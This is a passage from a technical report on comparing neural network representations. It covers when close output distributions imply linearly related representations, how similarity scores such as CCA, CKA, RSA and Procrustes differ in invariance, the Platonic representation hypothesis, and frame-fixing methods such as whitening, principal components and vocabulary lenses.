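Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have nearly equal output distributions while their representations remain far from any linear relation. This can happen even when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the models is arbitrarily small. The KL divergence is the standard measure of the difference between two distributions p and p′, and equals the average of log(p/p′) under p.

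The construction rearranges the token vectors, and a version with four tokens is small enough to check by hand. In the first model, "cat" is north of the origin, "dog" is east, "ship" is south and "truck" is west, all at distance ρ. Each text has a context vector of length 1 that points at its most likely token. In the second model, "dog" and "ship" are swapped, along with the context vectors that point at them.

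After a text that calls for "cat", both models give "cat" the score ρ and "truck" the score 0. The first gives "dog" 0 and "ship" −ρ, while the second gives "dog" −ρ and "ship" 0. The models therefore differ only in how they divide the small probability that remains. But the context vectors for "cat" and "ship" add up to zero in the first model and are at right angles in the second, so no linear map connects the two models' context vectors.

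In the table, the mean canonical correlation measures how closely linear readouts of one model can match linear readouts of the other, and is 1 for a perfect linear relation. The logit distance measures how far apart the models' scores are.

| Length ρ | Probability of the top token | KL divergence | Logit distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
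| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 14.1 | 0.5 |

In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length rose from 3 to 18, and the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

They also looked for the effect in trained models, using CIFAR-10 classifiers whose last representation had only two dimensions. The images of each class formed a cluster in this representation. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. This shows that almost equally good models can have differently arranged representations. But the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, which is large for ten classes, so their outputs were not nearly equal. Representing ten classes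 in two dimensions also makes such rearrangements more likely than they would be at a normal width.

The construction works because each model is almost certain of one token. Ordinary text often leaves several tokens plausible, and in those contexts a small KL divergence constrains the log ratios between them. It only weakly constrains the log ratios involving the thousands of implausible tokens, so the problem is probably milder for language models but doesn't disappear.

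### Distances that do give a guarantee

Nielsen and colleagues then defined a distance under which close models do have similar representations. For each token, it rescales each model's log-probabilities by how much they vary across inputs relative to a reference token, then measures how much the difference between the two models' rescaled values varies. It takes the largest such value over the tokens, along with similar terms for the inputs. If this distance is at most ε, a dissimilarity score between the representations is at most 2dε.

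Since two unrelated representations score about 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d). At a width of 768, that is 0.00065. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to apply, even with two dimensions. In a synthetic task, networks with wider hidden layers were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. This relationship held even where the bound was uninformative.

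The 2026 successor, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. Shift each model's scores so that they average zero over the tokens, subtract one model's scores from the other's, add up the squares, and average over inputs. The square root of the result is the logit distance, and it satisfies

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − (logit distance)² / (dμ).

Here μ is the smallest variance of the first model's scores along their d principal components. The bound holds because the scores have a variance of at least μ along each component, so a small error in the scores can account for only a small share of the variance along any of them.

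The two models' scores must be very close for this bound to be useful, as some made-up but reasonable numbers show. With 50,000 tokens, a width of 1,000 and μ = 2, dμ = 2,000. If the scores typically differ by 0.2 per token, the squared distance is 50,000 × 0.04 = 2,000, and the bound guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a correlation of 0.9 requires a typical difference of about 0.06. A single direction that the model hardly uses makes μ small and weakens the guarantee for all the other directions.

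The KL divergence can bound the logit distance only if no token's probability ever falls below some τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 0.00002, so the factor is at least 23 million. The paper proves that the dependence on τ can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

This matters for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, usually by minimizing the KL divergence between their output distributions. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained to minimize the distance between logits instead had representations closer to a linear transformation of the teacher's, and linear probes recovered more of the teacher's concepts from them. Anyone who plans to use a teacher's probe on its student should therefore compare the two models' logits directly,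 because a low KL divergence isn't enough.

### Earlier layers

All the results so far concern the last representation, where the remaining computation is a dot product and a softmax. At earlier layers, even exactly equal outputs don't imply a linear relation. Consider two networks that each have one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons and that both return their input x unchanged, for x between −5 and 5:

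- The first has the hidden representation (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) and subtracts the second entry from the first.
- The second has the hidden representation (ReLU(x + 5), 0) and subtracts 5 from the first entry.

The all-or-none result doesn't extend to hidden layers in general, as the following example shows. For x = −1, 0 and 1, the first network's representations are (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the second's are (4, 0), (5, 0) and (6, 0). The middle vector is the midpoint of the other two only in the second network. Linear maps preserve midpoints, with or without a shift, so none can carry the second network's representations onto the first's. In the first network, adding the two entries gives |x|, so a linear probe for |x| is perfect. In the second, if positive and negative inputs are equally common, the best linear probe for |x| does no better than a constant guess.

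Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, found a condition under which something similar does hold. Suppose that training always leads to the same input-output function, and that the layers after the one in question stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then two training runs give representations at that layer that differ by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error of at most

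ε = c√(2L + L²),

where c doesn't depend on the model. At L = 0, the relation is exact. The error grows quickly from there, since the square root is already 0.14 at L = 0.01 and 0.46 at L = 0.1. In the ReLU example, the condition fails at the bend. The representations (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0) are 0.14 apart, but their outputs are 0.2 apart, a factor of 1.41.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test, but point out that several common regularisation methods push networks towards preserving distances. The condition may still fail in the middle of a language model. Two texts can differ in many ways that don't affect the next token, and later layers can discard those differences. Discarding them shrinks some distances almost to zero, which makes L large. The guarantee is therefore weakest for information that a middle layer holds and the output doesn't use, which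 is often what a probe is meant to find.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last-layer representations were much more linearly related than those at three earlier layers. The original theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models, because they have different widths and don't predict equally well.

If two models have the same vocabulary and their scores are close, it is reasonable to start by assuming that a linear map relates their last representations. Matching outputs don't justify that assumption for intermediate layers. Whether two models can share a frame there depends on the pair of models and the layer, and one can test it by fitting a map on some inputs and measuring its error on others.

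## Step five: comparing two models with a similarity score

A similarity score takes two models' representations of the same inputs and returns one number, without first putting the models in the same frame. The number doesn't change when either model's coordinates change by a transformation in some group, so choosing a score means choosing that group. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey dozens of scores in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* and argue that the group should contain exactly the changes one considers irrelevant. Two copies of the same network can look different if the group is too small, and representations that differ in a way that matters can get a perfect score if it is too large.

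### Five scores and their formulas

Let X be a table with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each coordinate of model A's representation. Let Y be the same table for model B, with the rows in the same order. We first subtract each column's mean, so that adding the same vector to all of a model's representations does not change the score. As before, |M|² is the sum of the squared entries of M.

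Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one readout of each model such that the two sets of values are as strongly correlated as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb), over all coefficient vectors a and b.

The next canonical correlation, ρ₂, is the highest one achievable with readouts uncorrelated with those already found. Repeating this step gives as many correlations as the smaller of the two widths. The usual score is their mean. An invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't alter the set of values that linear readouts can produce, so this score is invariant under GL(d). A variant called SVCCA first discards the principal components with the least variance. Stretching some directions more than others can change which components it discards, so in general its score is invariant only under O(d) and an overall scaling.

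The Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation or reflection Q:

min |XQ − Y| = √(|X|² + |Y|² − 2s),

where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY (for a diagonal matrix, the absolute values of its diagonal entries). The distance is invariant under O(d). Dividing s by |X||Y| gives a similarity between 0 and 1 that is also unaffected by an overall scaling.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

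|XᵀY|² / (|XᵀX| · |YᵀY|).

Another way to compute the same number is to take the dot product of every pair of input representations in each model, treat each n × n table as one long vector, and take the cosine between the two vectors. CKA depends only on dot products, so it is invariant under O(d). The cosine also divides by the vectors' lengths, so rescaling all of a model's representations by the same factor doesn't change the score.

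Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, works with distances. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs within each model and then correlates the two lists, usually by rank:

RSA = corr(distances in A, distances in B).

The group of transformations that leave a representational similarity analysis (RSA) score unchanged depends on the distance used to compare inputs. Euclidean and cosine distances make the score invariant under O(d). According to Klabunde and colleagues, the original version of RSA compared two inputs by the Pearson correlation of their activations, which is not invariant under all rotations. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, as LayerNorm does, so the only rotations that preserve it are those that map the all-ones vector to itself or its negative.

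Permutation matching pairs each neuron in A with a different neuron in B and averages the correlations:

(1/d) Σ corr(Xᵢ, Y_π(i)), for the best pairing π,

where Xᵢ is column i of X. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so the score is invariant under permutations combined with positive scalings, which is the group of a ReLU layer.

### Four inputs and six answers

Suppose model A represents four inputs as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Model B stretches the first axis threefold and represents them as (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). All the matrices in the formulas are then diagonal:

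- XᵀX has diagonal entries 2 and 2.
- YᵀY has diagonal entries 18 and 2.
- XᵀY has diagonal entries 6 and 2.

The models' first coordinates are perfectly correlated, as are their second coordinates, so both canonical correlations are 1. The normalised Procrustes similarity is (6 + 2)/(√4 · √20) ≈ 0.89. Linear CKA is (36 + 4)/(√8 · √328) ≈ 0.78. The last column of the table shows the scores after model B's coordinates are also rotated by 45°.

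| Score | Invariant under | A and B | A and rotated B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | GL(d) | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised Procrustes similarity | O(d), overall scaling | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Linear CKA | O(d), overall scaling | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, ranks | O(d), overall scaling | 0 | 0 |
| RSA, cosine distance, ranks | O(d), overall scaling | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation matching | Permutations, positive scalings | 1 | 0.63 |

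A canonical correlation of 1 means that every linear readout of one model has an exact counterpart in the other, so a new, unpenalised probe trained on model B can extract whatever a probe on model A could. The score doesn't measure how large each property is in either model.

The square of the Procrustes similarity, 0.80, is the share of B's variance that A reproduces after the best rotation and one overall rescaling. The uneven stretch accounts for all of the remaining 20%. CKA is the cosine between two tables of dot products and has no equally direct meaning as a share of variance.

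The two RSA scores differ because stretching an axis moves these points apart without changing the angles between them. With Euclidean distance, the two pairs of opposite points are tied as the farthest apart in A. In B, one pair is the farthest apart and the other is the closest, so their contributions to the rank correlation cancel. An RSA score of 0.7 between two models therefore means little without the distance used to compute it.

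CKA can also be high when much of the two representations is unrelated. Suppose both models have width 100 and share one direction with variance 100. Their other 99 directions each have variance 1 and are independent between the models. With many inputs, the mean canonical correlation is 0.01, the normalised Procrustes similarity is 0.50 and CKA is 0.99. The unrelated directions hold about half the variance, but CKA squares the variances before adding them, so the shared direction counts 10,000 times as much as any other. An outlier dimension like those in step two could produce a high CKA in this way if its value varies across inputs.

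### Should a score ignore every invertible map?

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA because they thought a similarity score should not be invariant under all of GL(d). They first considered layers at least as wide as the number of inputs, where the inputs' representations can all be linearly independent. An invertible matrix can map any set of linearly independent vectors onto any other set of the same size, so a score that is invariant under all such matrices gives the same result for every linearly independent set of representations, including one made of random numbers.

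Subtracting the column means removes one dimension, so canonical correlations become uninformative once both layers have a width of at least n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. With four inputs, two unrelated layers of width three would normally have three canonical correlations of exactly 1.

The scores are too high well before that point. For two unrelated representations, the mean squared canonical correlation is about d/(n − 1), where d is the larger width and n is the number of inputs. With 2,000 inputs and a width of 768, it is 0.38. At a fixed width, using more inputs solves the problem, and so does fitting the readouts on some inputs and measuring the correlations on others. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than there are images in the training set, which makes it difficult to use enough inputs, but more text for a language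 model is usually easy to find.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also gives an argument against canonical correlations that would hold even with unlimited data. Gradient descent learns faster along directions with large variance, so stretching a layer's activations changes what the network learns next. The paper also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 images from different random weights have similar leading principal components. The relative variance along different directions therefore seems to be a reproducible result of training, and canonical correlations discard it. In the paper's experiments, CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different initial weights, which CCA could not do reliably.

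This argument assumes plain gradient descent. Adam isn't equivariant under rotations either (see step two), so for a model trained with Adam the same reasoning would also count against invariance under O(d), leaving little more than permutations and sign flips.

The standard reply is the identity from the start of the report, that a linear layer reading the representation can absorb any invertible map. The stretch therefore doesn't change what the rest of the network can compute. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) questions this by pointing out that batch normalisation is an invertible linear map that changes a network's behaviour. The behaviour changes only because the next layer's weights don't adjust to cancel the map. The example is relevant to how a network trains, but it doesn't refute the identity for a finished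 network.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which the two sides would agree. It constructs linearly related hidden layers that feed identical outputs to the next layer. It then removes the freedom to rescale features, duplicate them or add redundant ones, and proves that if the resulting reduced representations are linearly related, their CKA is 1. Trained networks aren't in this reduced form, so a low CKA between them may still reflect only differences in scaling, duplication or redundancy.

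### Deciding who will read the representation

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) choose the group based on how the representation will be used. They begin with a family of permitted predictors, such as all linear maps. A representation's usable information about a target is how much the best predictor in the family reduces the prediction loss, compared with predicting without the representation.

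To compare two models, they predict one representation from the other and compute

1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the target).

They do this in both directions and keep the lower value. The four-point example gives the following values.

| Permitted maps | B from A | A from B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| The same, with one overall scale | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
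| All linear maps with a shift | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The −1 means that a rotated copy of B predicts A worse than a constant would, because B's vectors are too long. Allowing a larger family of maps cannot lower the score, because it still includes the best map from the smaller one.

Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 58 image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers, and the scores were in the expected order for every pair. They also checked whether familiar measures track the score for rotations with one overall scale. In fully connected networks, that score accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA, 91% in RSA and 65% in SVCCA. This relationship is empirical and needn't hold elsewhere. In the width-100 example, CKA is 0.99 but the corresponding score is only 0.25.

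They measured functional similarity separately, by connecting one network's early layers to another's later layers through a trained linear map and checking how much accuracy the combined network retained. It nearly always remained accurate when the representations were very similar. It often remained accurate even when they were not, because a classifier needs only the information relevant to its classes. None of the networks were transformers.

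The choice of similarity score depends on how the representations will be used. If someone plans to train new linear probes on both models and has enough data, canonical correlations are suitable. If the next step is a nearest-neighbour search or a ridge probe, lengths and angles matter, so a score invariant only under O(d) is more suitable. Permutation matching is appropriate for claims about individual neurons.

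The architecture still limits which differences could be just changes of coordinates. CKA and normalised Procrustes similarity don't depend on the frame in a residual stream with RMSNorm, but they do depend on it for the values inside an attention head. Klabunde and colleagues also describe intermediate scores. One partly equalises the variances before rotating, with a setting that changes which maps leave the score unchanged, from O(d) to all invertible maps. Another, due to Godfrey and colleagues, adapts CKA to the ReLU group.

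### Equivalent networks that no linear map connects

The ReLU example in step four showed that two networks can compute the same function even when no linear map connects their hidden layers. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows how a symmetry of the inputs can produce a continuous family of such networks.

In the simplest example, the inputs are points on a circle, each given by an angle θ. The hidden layer has four ReLU neurons whose preferred angles are φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the difference between θ and its preferred angle, or zero if the cosine is negative.

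The network can recover its input exactly for every φ. Subtracting the third neuron's activation from the first's gives cos(θ − φ), and subtracting the fourth's from the second's gives sin(θ − φ). The output weights then rotate the point with these coordinates back by φ.

The angles between representations nevertheless depend on φ. At φ = 0°, the inputs at 0° and 90° each activate a different single neuron, so the cosine between their representations is 0. At φ = 45°, each input activates two neurons equally, one of them shared, so the cosine is 0.5. Linear CKA between the φ = 0° and φ = 45° networks is 0.82 on four inputs spaced 90° apart.

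Switching to a score with a larger invariance group doesn't remove the difference. Over the whole circle, the four canonical correlations are 1, 1, 0.89 and 0. The two correlations of 1 correspond to cos θ and sin θ, which the output uses. The correlation of 0 corresponds to |cos(θ − φ)| − |sin(θ − φ)|, which a linear readout can extract from the hidden layer but the output doesn't need. A linear probe for |cos θ| − |sin θ| is perfect in the network with φ = 0° and no better than a constant guess in the one with φ = 45°. The scores therefore reflect a real difference between the hidden layers, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the networks behave differently.

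Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call φ a gauge variable, but changing φ isn't a gauge transformation in the sense used here, because no map between the hidden layers' coordinates produces the change. They prove more generally that if a symmetry preserves the distribution of inputs, and the task and its loss respect that symmetry, then applying it to the encoding and adjusting the readout leaves the expected loss unchanged. The result doesn't cover tasks that break the symmetry, such as telling upright images from tilted ones.

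They also looked for the effect in trained networks. They trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character and estimated φ from each network's hidden neurons. Reconstruction error was essentially unrelated to φ (correlation 0.03), but CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their values of φ grew (correlation −0.91).

The effect shrinks quickly as more neurons cover the circle. For n neurons of this kind, where n is a multiple of four, the cosine between two test inputs varies with φ by up to (2/n) tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.02 for sixteen. A wide layer can still show a large effect, because noisy training sometimes merged 15 neurons into four directions, and a penalty on activations left only four active. The evidence comes from small networks and from inputs with an exact rotational symmetry. Text has few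 obvious symmetries of this sort, so it is unclear how much the effect matters for language models.

### Choosing what to compare

All these groups act on the columns of X. The rows depend on which inputs the analyst includes and whether they are averaged into categories, and no invariance property keeps a score from changing with those choices. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) measures how much these choices matter.

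They used vowels because two resonances of the vocal tract give each vowel a position on a plane, so the correct arrangement is known independently of any model. For each of 27 representations of speech in 15 languages, they used RSA to compare the distances between vowel categories with those on the plane. The median score was 0.90 for pre-trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for simple spectral features and 0.50 for untrained networks. They then examined how the gap between the pre-trained models and the spectral features depended on the analysis.

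In English, which had 28 vowel categories, the gap of interest was 0.0545. Two random sets of five categories gave gaps that differed by 0.146 on average. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the gap by only 0.005. Restricting the draws to sets as spread out as those of real languages removed about a fifth of the variation.

Changing the measure had a smaller effect. Khaous and Wisniewski put RSA, CKA and Procrustes similarity on a common scale by expressing the gap as a percentage of the distance between an untrained network's score and a perfect score. The gap was 9.4% with RSA, 8.7% with CKA and 6.7% with Procrustes.

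Rankings were more stable than the sizes of the gaps. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations, rankings from two random sets of fourteen English vowels correlated at 0.84, but rankings from sets of five correlated at only 0.31. Rankings from RSA and Procrustes on the English data correlated at 0.64. So the choice of vowels affected the size of the gap more than the choice of measure did, but it affected rankings more only when the sets were small.

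These results concern averaged categories and an acoustic reference, and the finding about which categories to include is based only on English. When each row is a single sentence or image, researchers don't have to choose a grouping, but they still have to choose the sentences or images.

The choice of layers can also affect the comparison. Many studies report the best score over all of a model's layers, which gives deep models more chances to score well by luck. When Khaous and Wisniewski compared models at matched depth, none of 32 reported advantages over single-layer baselines remained. They estimate that picking the best layer accounted for 46% of the typical margin.

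### What might converge between image and language models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge on a shared representation of the world as they get larger. Two such networks have no coordinates in common, so the hypothesis has to be about some invariant quantity, and much of the later dispute is about which one.

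The blog essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* outlines the theoretical argument. Contrastive training pulls the representations of related items together and pushes those of unrelated items apart. Under suitable assumptions, it makes the dot product of two items a and b approach

log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))] + constant,

where p(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If images and captions both record the world without losing information, these probabilities are the same for both. An image model and a text model should then have the same dot products up to a constant.

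Dot products are invariant under O(d), and linear CKA compares them directly. But *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA. Huh and colleagues relied instead on mutual nearest neighbours, the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. This score stays the same under any change that preserves the order of each input's neighbours, so a high score is evidence for a weaker claim than that the two models' dot products are equal.

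Neighbour overlap and CKA are both above zero on average for unrelated models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two independent representations of n inputs share on average k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours, whatever their widths. This is 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. For CKA, the chance level grows roughly as d/n when the width d is small compared with n. It is about 0.43 for independent normal data with 1,024 inputs, width 768 and equal variance in every direction. Real representations have less even variances, which lowers this number, but a wider model can still get a higher CKA score with every other model simply because it is wider.

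Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in A is paired with a random input in B, and compute the score again. Repeat many times.
3. Take a high quantile of these scores, such as the 95th percentile, as the new zero. Set anything below it to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect score is still 1.

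If the study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, each shuffle also has to use the highest score over all pairs. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 32-layer one involves 384 pairs, and the highest of 384 chance scores is well above their average.

After this correction, the convergence in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared, but the networks' agreement on which inputs are neighbours remained significant. The distances to those neighbours did not converge. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

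Koepke and colleagues question even that. They kept 1,024 queries and enlarged the set of candidate neighbours. The table gives their results for an image model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLlama, with the chance level k/n.

| Neighbours | Items to choose from | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.0098 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.00098 |
| 10 | 15 million | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |
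| 1 | 15 million | 0.001 | 0.00000007 |

Agreement is still thousands of times higher than chance with 15 million items, so the two models share something. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree on neighbours at every scale. With only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. With millions, the nearest neighbour in the image model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in the language model is a caption about the same make.

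Their other results fit this explanation. Agreement stayed stable when they kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the items as the collection grew. They also argue that Gröger and colleagues' finding doesn't establish fine-grained agreement, because ten neighbours out of about 1,000 are again 1% of the data. On this reading, image and language models share only broad categories.

More capable language models didn't close the gap either, since the trend reported by Huh and colleagues levelled off for recent models. Part of the disagreement comes from the score itself, which is lower when two models have different but equally good neighbours. Agreement fell further when Koepke and colleagues allowed several valid captions for each image.

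Two models trained on the same kind of data can still agree closely. In the same tests, agreement within pairs of image models and within pairs of language models remained high and stable as the collection grew.

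## Step six: giving each model coordinates by the same recipe

A similarity score doesn't provide coordinates for either model. Plotting inputs, naming an axis or comparing the same entry in both models requires a frame. One way to get one is to apply the same recipe to each model separately. This avoids fitting a map between the models, so there is no flexible map that could create agreement that wasn't there. But every recipe leaves some freedom in the coordinates, and most also discard some information about the model.

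### Whitening

Let h be a model's representation of an input with the mean subtracted, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, the average of hhᵀ over a chosen set of inputs. Whitening replaces h with Σ^(−1/2)h, so that every direction has variance 1. Cain calls the result a canonical gauge, but whitening fixes only lengths and angles, not the axes.

Suppose someone first changes the layer's coordinates to Dh. The covariance becomes DΣDᵀ, and whitening now gives

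(DΣDᵀ)^(−1/2) Dh = Q Σ^(−1/2)h, where Q = (DΣDᵀ)^(−1/2) D Σ^(1/2).

Multiplying Q by its transpose gives

QQᵀ = (DΣDᵀ)^(−1/2) (DΣDᵀ) (DΣDᵀ)^(−1/2) = I,

so Q is a rotation or reflection. Whitening therefore reduces GL(d) to O(d). Cosines between whitened vectors no longer depend on D, but the value of coordinate 17 still does. Similarity scores inherit this: for two models of equal width, linear CKA on whitened representations is the mean squared canonical correlation.

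Labelled data can determine part of the remaining rotation. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) whitens a layer and then chooses an orthogonal matrix so that examples of the j-th concept have high values on the j-th axis. Using the same labelled examples for two models could give them axes labelled with the same concepts. But with k concepts in a layer of width d, the labels don't determine the rotation among the other d − k axes.

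The frame also depends on the inputs used to compute Σ. A direction that varies a lot in computer code may hardly vary in news articles, so whitening would shrink it if Σ came from the code and enlarge it if Σ came from the articles. Both models therefore need to be run on the same large set of inputs. With only d + 1 inputs in general position, whitening puts every pair of them at the same distance, whatever the network has learned. Canonical correlations had the same problem with small samples.

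A more practical worry is that whitening amplifies noise in weak directions. In Cain's digits network, the variances along the principal directions ran from about 0.015 to 36.6. If every direction contained noise with a hypothetical variance of 0.01, noise would account for 0.03% of the variance along the strongest direction and 67% along the weakest. Before whitening, the weakest direction contributes about 0.04% as much to squared distances as the strongest. After whitening, the two contribute equally, although most of the variance along the weakest is noise.

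The usual remedies are to drop the directions with the least variance or to add a small constant to every variance before taking the inverse square root. Neither is exactly invariant under GL(d), because a general D changes which directions have the least variance.

Whitening is most useful where the architecture allows any invertible linear change of coordinates, GL(d), as in a linear hidden layer or the values of an attention head. It is harder to justify in a residual stream with RMSNorm, because there it removes differences in variance that are not artifacts of the choice of coordinates.

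### Principal components

Principal component analysis also takes its axes from Σ, using the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … in order of decreasing variance. The i-th coordinate of an input is uᵢ·h. If the layer rotates, the eigenvectors rotate with it and the coordinates stay the same up to sign, since −uᵢ is an equally valid choice of eigenvector. If the variances are distinct, the recipe therefore reduces the freedom from O(d) to a choice of sign for each axis. Requiring some reference input to have positive coordinates fixes the signs, as long as none of those coordinates is close to zero.

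The recipe doesn't remove the GL(d) ambiguity, because stretching the space changes which directions have the most variance. Whitening first doesn't help, because it makes the variance equal in every direction and leaves no basis for choosing among them.

Nearly equal variances cause a milder version of the same trouble. Take two independent coordinates with variances 2 and 1.9. In a sample of about 1,500 inputs, their estimated covariance will typically be off by 0.05. The angle θ by which such an error turns the principal axes satisfies

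tan 2θ = 2 × 0.05 / (2 − 1.9) = 1,

so the axes turn by 22.5°. With variances of 2 and 1 the same error turns them by 2.9°. Two models can thus have the same plane of variation and quite different second and third components inside it. When variances are close, it is safer to compare the plane than the axes.

If the analyst keeps all the principal components, lengths and angles are unchanged. For a residual stream with RMSNorm, this makes principal components a better choice than whitening, provided the leading variances are well separated and an outlier dimension doesn't take up the first component.

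One could also impose the axes during training. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, drew a random orthogonal basis for each run of a 125-million-parameter transformer and penalised correlations between the stream's coordinates in that basis. Seven of eight runs converged. In the early layers, the sum of squared correlations was 3 to 28 times smaller in the prescribed basis than in comparison bases. Perplexity rose from 19.1 to 19.5.

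Oskin suggests that models trained into one shared basis would be directly comparable without any alignment. The experiment didn't test this, because each run had its own basis. Oskin also notes, in a different context, that a second-moment matrix that is diagonal in some axes stays diagonal when those axes are reordered or change sign. Two models could therefore both have diagonal second-moment matrices in the shared basis and still put the same concept on different axes.

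### Reading a layer through the vocabulary

Language models come with a set of named readouts, the rows of the unembedding W_U. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies them to an earlier layer as if it were the last:

scores = W_U norm(h_ℓ).

The input now has one named coordinate per token. Rotating the whole stream by Q turns h_ℓ into Qh_ℓ and W_U into W_UQᵀ, so the scores don't change and there is no sign or rotation left to choose.

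The weakness of this method is that it assumes a direction means the same thing at layer ℓ as at the final layer. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues (2023) replaces h_ℓ by A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ, and fits A_ℓ and b_ℓ at each layer so that the resulting predictions match the model's final output. This reads earlier layers better, but the fitted map can use anything in h_ℓ that correlates with the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output on problems with unspoken intermediate steps. Two models that reach the same answer by different routes might therefore look more alike than they are when compared this way.

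Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens from step three, uses

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over positions t, later or equal positions t′, and a thousand ordinary texts. Setting J_ℓ = I gives back the logit lens. The Jacobian lens's scores survive even a change of coordinates at one layer alone, because J_ℓ becomes J_ℓD⁻¹ when h_ℓ becomes Dh_ℓ. (Only norms of J_ℓ suffer from the rescaling in step three.)

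Averaging loses information too. If adding some vector raises the score of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average effect is zero and the lens misses it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by writing the length of J_ℓv as a product of three factors: how strongly v affects the last layer, how steady the effect is across later positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. A direction that the lens picks out may explain almost none of the variance in the activations, because none of these factors measures the variance along v.

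#### Matching the vocabularies

Token scores give a model one coordinate per token, so two models share coordinates only for the tokens they have in common. If "elephant" is one token in model A and two in model B, model B has no coordinate for the whole word. Probabilities aren't directly comparable even for shared tokens, because the softmax sum includes tokens that the other model lacks. Differences between scores don't depend on that sum, so one can keep the shared tokens and subtract each input's mean score over them. A shared token may still be used differently in the two models, for example if model B also uses it as the first piece of longer words.

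*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares 23 language models from five families with different tokenizers. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, 13,369 passed the paper's filters and were single tokens in all five families. For a sample of 1,456 words, Murphy and Brostow computed each word's lens vector J_ℓᵀu, where u is the word's row of the unembedding. They then took the cosines between words within each model and compared them across models. The CKA of these cosines rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002.

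Much of that agreement comes from the unembedding. With J_ℓ = I the score was 0.64, and with trained unembeddings but randomly reset blocks it was 0.57. So 0.57 is a better baseline than zero, and the learned layers add about 0.2 to it.

Lens vectors are readouts, so their cosines are independent of the frame only because normalisation restricts the stream's changes of frame to rotations and an overall scale. Murphy and Brostow also used a version that doesn't need this restriction, which weights the vectors by Σ, the covariance of the activations h. If v and w are the lens vectors of two tokens, vᵀΣw is the covariance of the tokens' raw scores, v·h and w·h, over the inputs. It measures whether the scores rise and fall together, which doesn't depend on the frame. CKA on this version reached 0.91 in late layers, against 0.54 with random blocks.

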